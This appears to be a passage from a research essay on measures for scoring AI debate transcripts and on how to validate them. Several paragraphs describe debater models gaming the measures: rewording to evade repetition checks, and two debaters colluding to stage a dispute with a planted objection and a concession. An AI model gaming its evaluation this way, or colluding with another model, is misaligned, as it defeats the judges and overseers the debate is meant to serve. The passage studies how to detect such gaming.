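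**Repetition.** Visser's game forbids players to make exactly the same move twice, but a language model can easily reword a move. Lai's similarity score should detect this, but its correlation with human judgements of repetition was only 0.195. The score also doesn't distinguish rebuttals from repetition, so penalising similarity could discourage debaters from replying directly.

Lai also tried telling debaters to add something new in every turn. This reduced similarity by about the same amount in English and Chinese, but ratings for engagement and final argument quality improved significantly only in English. A debater can therefore get a better repetition score without arguing noticeably better. Lai only prompted the debaters, and training them on the score could widen the gap between the score and the quality of their arguments.

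A fixed limit on similarity could also be unfair. Chinese debates scored higher than English ones, but when Lai translated the Chinese debates into English, most of the gap disappeared on the study's main measure. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the language, or from how the software represents it, rather than from how much the debaters repeated themselves.

If both debaters receive the score for the whole transcript, they can work together to earn a high score by staging a dispute. The opponent could raise an objection that it knows the proponent can answer, wait for the answer and concede. The transcript would look exactly like the productive version of the patch debate. Scoring the debaters separately and rewarding only the winner would make staging less attractive, but it would also give the loser another reason never to concede.

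An evaluator could avoid some of these problems by using the measures only to audit debates and never to train debaters. The measures would then do less to improve how models argue. Developers would still create some pressure to game the measures if they chose which models to release based on the scores.

### How to test the measures

Nobody can tell from the rules alone whether such scores are useful. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) presents a game in which only recommendations that survive criticism reach the user. It similarly says that the rules provide a way to control quality, but that people have to use the system to find out whether it works.

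A validation study could begin with transcripts whose type is known because researchers instructed some pairs of models to argue, others to trade concessions and others to give in after a few turns. Models told to bargain may do so more obviously than models that start bargaining without being told to, so the study should also include ordinary debates.

Small edits to the dialogues would make the test more precise, because a measure that works should respond to them. Piwek, Amidei and Stoyanchev (2025), in *Coherence of Argumentative Dialogue Snippets*, test theories of dialogue by replacing utterances, and researchers could do the same here. If they replace the newer coverage report in the productive version with an irrelevant fact, the opponent's concession should change from justified to unjustified. If they delete the offer from the bargaining version, the count of conditional concessions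 should fall to zero, but the two concessions should still lack a reason.

Experts would then label the moves without knowing which model wrote them, what its instructions were, or which answer was correct. At least two people should label each transcript independently before they discuss any differences, as Chang and Chang plan for their benchmark. The labeling instructions should also distinguish agreement from politeness. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* provides a useful model. It tells its AI judge to ignore politeness, assigned roles and apparent model identities, and to rate only how far a reply supports the other agent's central position.

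Software would label the same transcripts, and researchers should report its accuracy for each type of move. They should also calculate the seven measures from both sets of labels, because a few mistakes about concessions could make the scores useless even if overall accuracy was high.

The most important test is whether the scores predict when a judge will reach the right answer. This requires questions with known answers and judges who don't know them. The study has to control for length and fluency, which might both persuade judges and raise scores, and for the judge's opinion before the debate. Running several debates on each question would also let researchers compare good and bad debates about the same problem instead of comparing easy problems with hard ones.

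Such a study would need to be fairly large. If judges are right 70% of the time after high-scoring debates and 60% of the time after low-scoring ones, researchers would need about 360 independent verdicts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. They might well find no difference, since Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates without making the judge noticeably worse.

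A positive result would apply only to debaters that weren't trying to raise their scores. The researchers would therefore also have to train some debaters on the measures and track the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues used a similar method to detect gaming, by tracking the judge's accuracy during training. If the debaters' scores rise while the judge's accuracy falls, the debaters have learned to game the measures, even if the measures had predicted accuracy well until then.
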